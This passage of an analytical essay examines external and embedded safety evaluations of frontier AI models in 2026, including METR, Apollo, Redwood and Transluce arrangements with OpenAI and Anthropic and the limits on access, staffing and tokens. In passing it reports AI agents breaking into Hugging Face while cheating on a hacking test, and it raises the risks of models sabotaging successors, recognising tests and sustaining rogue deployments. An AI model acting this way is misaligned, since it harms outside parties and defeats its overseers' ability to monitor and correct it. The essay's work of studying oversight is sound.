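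This format gives METR more time to test, because it can prepare in advance and no launch date cuts the work short. It does less to ease the limits on tokens and staff. METR had to work with four companies at once, and the report came out on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment ended. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by more than 40% in nine weeks. METR expected agents to become substantially better at sustaining rogue deployments within months.

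METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so an assessment on this schedule can't replace tests of individual models. AISI has suggested testing when risk is likely to rise, for example when a model in training beats the previous best, when a model gets a major update such as a new tool, or when outside advances help users get more from existing models. This would miss fewer important changes than testing on a fixed calendar, but testers would again have to work at short notice.

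The larger objection to METR's report is about accountability. The four companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw without METR announcing it until it approved its own non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also omitted some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced these choices, but stood by its conclusions.

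### Testers inside the company

Embedded evaluators can start testing long before a launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late. Its main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Apollo argues that no such test could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

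Apollo gives three reasons for moving tests earlier. First, some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, for example if the model sabotages its successor. Second, other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and a tester can't learn about these procedures from the model alone. Third, models may recognise a test, the problem that led Apollo to give no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

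The argument is stronger for earlier access than for any particular arrangement. A tester could receive early checkpoints remotely, which would help with the first problem, but checking a company's procedures requires internal records and conversations with staff. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

#### The first visits to OpenAI

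METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, tried a small version of this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site and their OpenAI laptops stayed in the building.

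The pilot gave OpenAI a 61-page report with detailed findings to act on. A broad summary became public on 22 October, ten weeks after the visit ended. With only this summary, readers had little evidence for judging the findings, and the researchers had agreed not to disclose independently what OpenAI had redacted.

The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, two of them from METR, had even less time on site. They initially had two days at OpenAI and returned twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

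#### METR at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can challenge these publicly without revealing the redacted information.

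Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio started in this tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

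In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Testers need information from inside the company to measure this, because they can't tell from a finished model how quickly the company is building the next one.

#### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November cover four groups with different tasks. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will send six people to OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors during training, testing and internal use, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice. The team will publish two reports.

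METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The two organisations plan about eight weeks of further work in early 2027. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so the work is closer to a technical service than to an outside audit.

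A dash in the table marks a detail that the announcements and news reports leave out.

| Arrangement in 2026 | Outside staff | Length | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July | 2 | 3 weeks | Summary only; redactions not disclosed independently |
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | 3 | 6 days on site | – |
| METR at Anthropic, October | 6 | – | Narrow redactions, which METR can challenge |
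| Apollo at OpenAI, November | 6 | 4 months | Redactions of confidential information, whose effect Apollo can explain |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November | – | 6 weeks | No results about internal-only models |

Four months is far longer than the three weeks METR had with GPT-5. Tokens should also be less of a constraint, because OpenAI has promised Apollo and Transluce the computing they need for independent tests within the agreed scope, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

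### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

In September, after Anthropic had pledged to accept embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" too. Critics argue that the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She considers talking to staff important because it reveals what an outsider has overlooked (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

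Apollo's terms support much of this criticism. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods, and that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can also withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, but outsiders may find it hard to verify why it refused.

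OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. A footnote in the agreement OpenAI announced acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed in September. The accord calls for independent assessment but sets a weaker standard than Altman's promise.

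Judging by these terms, the critics are right that the access isn't employee-like. An employee can usually follow up an unexpected finding by asking a colleague or searching old messages, while Apollo may have to negotiate first. Mikita Balesni, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote that he had seen outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and scope. Negotiating also takes wall-clock time, which matters more in Transluce's six weeks than in Apollo's four months.

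The agreements still allow work that was impossible in a week with a finished model. Apollo can also explain publicly what it could not examine and how that limits its conclusions. This makes a narrow assessment more useful because readers can avoid treating it as a verdict on the whole company.

### Confidentiality and independence

Some limits on access are reasonable. Reuters reports that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also bear on the risks of its models. A tester who works with several developers might reveal one developer's secrets to another, even by accident.

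Testers also need to keep their test questions private, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. If a developer obtained the questions and trained on them, later scores would be a poor measure of the model's abilities. An embedded tester who runs private tests on the company's own computers would need protection against this.

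Measures that protect secrets can worsen the staff shortage. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects. If METR placed a separate team of six in each of the four companies in its risk report, it would need 24 people. Apollo Research argues that outside groups have an advantage because they can pool scarce expertise across developers, but strict separation between teams would remove part of that advantage.

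Commercial firms could supply more people but would be less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. This avoids one conflict of interest but limits the number of people to what donors will fund.

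Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal authority, while an AI company can choose its evaluators and decline to renew their access. An evaluator who wants to return therefore has a reason to avoid conflict, as METR's account of its own choices illustrates.

### Why access is not evidence

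Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make sure that outside access produces useful results. Access lets testers collect evidence, but someone still has to design a suitable test, run it and interpret the outcome. The Hugging Face investigators had more material than they could read, so access to more documents would not by itself have made their findings more reliable.

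Jacob Krell of the AI security company Suzu Labs made a similar objection to METR's arrangement with Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, leaving some areas unexamined. His company's business gives him a stake in the question, but the team's small size relative to the work supports his concern.

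Six people working for four months do about 100 person-weeks of work, compared with six person-weeks in the pilot by METR and Redwood. If they spent all of that time reading transcripts, at ten minutes each, they could get through about 25,000. A single large reinforcement learning run can produce far more transcripts than that, so the team has to read a sample or rely on AI agents. A random sample can miss rare misbehaviour. If one transcript in 100,000 shows sabotage, a random sample of 25,000 has only a 22% chance of including at least one.

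In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out that the AI tools evaluators use to inspect transcripts need evaluation themselves. Evaluating them takes more staff time. A tester could plant artificial examples of misconduct and measure how many the tool finds, as METR did with its monitor for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but real misconduct may look different.

Even careful tests may not predict how a model behaves outside them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results show much beyond the test's specific settings. Embedded testers can reduce this problem by studying records of real internal use, where the model isn't responding to an artificial scenario. This is a stronger reason to embed testers than the extra weeks alone.

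Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if testers have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. Like a late pre-release report, a four-month assessment that ends after launch comes too late to affect those decisions, unless the company agrees in advance to pause or restrict the model if the findings are bad.

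### Publishing the limits with every result

A more modest change would require no extra access. Testers could publish the token budget, turn limit, time limit and cost with every result, along with the dates of access and the checkpoint they tested. They would also need to state which tokens the budget counted and whether the time limit included waiting for a busy server. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a reason for this, describing a run's settings and conditions as part of what an evaluation measures.

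The most useful addition would be the number of failed runs that each limit cut off. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 runs, each with a budget of 10 million tokens. If only five of the failures reached the budget, a larger one could raise the success rate to at most 25%, provided the agent otherwise worked the same way. If 70 reached it, the rate could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. Both evaluations have the same score, but the first is much better evidence of an upper bound on the agent's success rate with a larger budget.

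Testing software has to detect when a run reaches a limit in order to stop it, so counting the runs stopped this way would take little work. Yet most of the published evaluations that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed did not even report the token budget.

Developers might object that token counts and costs for an unreleased model could help competitors estimate its price or efficiency. Testers could withhold exact costs until launch and still report the test limits, which they usually set themselves. Detailed costs could also help an attacker plan, but a tester can publish the budget for a whole evaluation without revealing which dangerous task was cheapest.

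METR has proposed a related rule for embedded work, that developers should allow transparency about access limits and redactions. The same statement should include token and time limits, because an evaluator with complete access to internal systems may still have run each test only briefly. A developer that reads "70 of 80 failures reached the token limit" knows which tests to extend before it treats the model as safe, although disclosure itself gives the tester no more time, tokens or staff.
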